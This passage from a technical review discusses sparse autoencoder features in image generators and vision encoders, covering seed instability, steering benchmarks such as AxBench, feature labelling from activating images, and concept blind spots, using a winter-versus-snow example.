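He and colleagues tested faces, dogs and churches, but no seasons. To apply their score to winter, a researcher would first have to decide which changes are side effects. If snow is the target and leaves count as another attribute, an edit that correctly bares the trees lowers the score. A better version would count leaves, light, ground and clothing as separate targets, and use only things that should stay the same, such as the camera angle and the number of people, in the denominator.

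### Features that change between training runs

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on chance, so it may not avoid the problem of stand-ins, even though nobody tells it to look for winter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data from the same language model and changed only the random starting weights. When two autoencoders each had about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. Autoencoders with the TopK rule, which many studies of image generators use, were less stable than an older type. They conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, but not a complete list of the features a model really uses.

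A winter feature from one dictionary could therefore be missing from the next. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independent training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Removing the unstable features had little effect, and many of them responded to rare surface details of the text.

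Gerasimov and colleagues also used an artificial example to show how unstable features can still reflect something real. Suppose winter scenes vary in a plane. One dictionary may describe the plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7). The dictionaries share no direction, but both pairs span the same plane. A researcher who trains two dictionaries on an image generator should therefore compare both the individual winter features and the subspaces they span.

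Another remedy is an archetypal sparse autoencoder, which limits what the dictionary can learn by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real activations from the training data. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) chose this type in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* so that their results would not depend on the random seed. This stability does not rule out stand-ins, because a snow feature could reappear in every run.

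### Are dictionaries better than simple methods?

*AxBench* (2025), a well-known benchmark for steering language models, is subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". It found that prompting was much more effective than adding features or training a low-rank adapter. As Jørgensen and Hansen describe it, an AI judge gives each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any scale gives zero.

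Jørgensen and Hansen reply that much of the problem was in the labels. The benchmark relied on a language model's descriptions of features. They instead matched features in Gemma 2 with the tags that users had put on posts in online forums, and chose a strength for each feature separately. For several forums, the features then steered the model about as well as the adapter did, but still not as well as prompting. They consider prompting a hard standard because the model was trained to follow prompts. They also concede that steering damages the model, though in a controlled way, and is therefore more useful for research than for products.

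They also found that features selected only for matching the tags steered well, and that adding a check for causal effect improved the results only slightly. Some of the mismatch that Kulkarni and colleagues found between what a feature responds to and what it causes may therefore come from poor labels, since their method had to choose each label from a list of 1,197 concepts.

The tests by Xu and colleagues allow a similar comparison in image generators. The gain is the rise in the SigLIP 2 score for the target inside the object's outline, and the last two columns give the LPIPS change in the rest of the picture:

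| Generator | Gain, new prompt | Gain, contrast vector | Gain, best single feature | Change elsewhere, new prompt | Change elsewhere, contrast vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.393 | 0.147 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.290 | 0.060 |
| SANA | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.421 | 0.219 |

The contrast vector beat the single feature in all three generators. Prompting produced the largest gain in two of them but changed the rest of the picture far more, partly because the other two methods acted only inside the outline. Prompting is therefore the better choice for anyone who just wants a winter picture. A dictionary is worth the effort if it shows what the winter vector consists of, such as separate features for snow and bare branches.

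### What a feature's strongest pictures leave open

People usually name a feature by looking at the pictures where it is most active. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can go wrong because two features can be active on nearly the same birds, and on the same parts of them, while one represents whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. Features for winter and for snow could be just as hard to tell apart if both respond to the same white fields.

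Gu and colleagues turned features in the vision encoders DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 up or down, then used a separate decoder to convert the result back into a picture. One feature responded most strongly to pictures that suggested it could represent pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail, or birds in flight. Turning it up only made the tail whiter.

To measure whether such pictures help, they gave an AI model different kinds of evidence about 1,000 features per dataset. The model then had to say which of two similar photographs activated the feature more, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the accuracies for DINOv3:

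| Evidence about the feature | Bird photographs (NABirds) | General photographs (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| A written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Pictures with high activation | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Pictures with high and low activation | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus pictures of the feature turned up and down | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Adding the altered pictures to the high and low examples helped in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and encoder, but usually by less than two points. The low examples made a bigger difference in the bird test. This suggests that a researcher studying a supposed winter feature could start by looking at winter pictures that don't activate it. If none of them contains snow, the feature probably detects snow rather than winter.

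The interventions were not fully reliable either. When Gu and colleagues turned a patch feature up or down, it moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. Features of the encoder's summary of the whole picture, which they changed through a combination of patch features, did so in 87.0%. They attribute the failures to limits of current dictionaries and decoders. An image generator needs no separate decoder, but a researcher should still check that a feature responds as intended before interpreting the picture.

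### Concepts missing from the dictionary or the pictures

Even a large dictionary can miss some concepts. The dictionary that Kulkarni and colleagues trained had features for 96% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 28% of 20,000 common English words. The second figure is less surprising because many of those words have no visible form. On two lists of concepts related to ImageNet, the collection of photographs they trained it on, the dictionary covered 73% and 55%.

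To fix this, they delete the least useful features and train new ones for concepts that the user names. On average, this improved their interpretability scores by 32.1% and their steering scores by 14.5%. A researcher could add a winter feature this way, but its meaning would depend on the labels. If an automatic labeller had marked every snowy picture as winter, the new feature would represent snow.

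The generator itself may also be unable to draw the pictures that a test needs. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept a blind spot if it is much rarer or much more common in generated pictures than in real ones. They took 10,000 captioned photographs, generated new pictures from the captions and ran both sets through a dictionary of 32,000 features for the vision encoder DINOv2. For each feature k, they compute

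δ(k) = σ(average activation in generated pictures − average activation in photographs)

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal averages give δ = 0.5. A value below 0.1, which requires a difference of less than about −2.2, marks a suppressed concept, and a value above 0.9 marks an exaggerated one. In tests of two versions of Stable Diffusion, PixArt and Kandinsky, the suppressed concepts included bird feeders and DVDs, and the exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds.

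The same measurement could show whether a generator draws too much snow for captions that mention winter, but it could miss errors in how features are combined. Suppose snow and bare trees each appear in half of the real winter photographs, but together in only a quarter. A generator that always draws both or neither could match the average for each feature but never draw a bare tree without snow. The researcher then cannot get the most important conflict picture from a prompt, and has to start from a real photograph with added noise.
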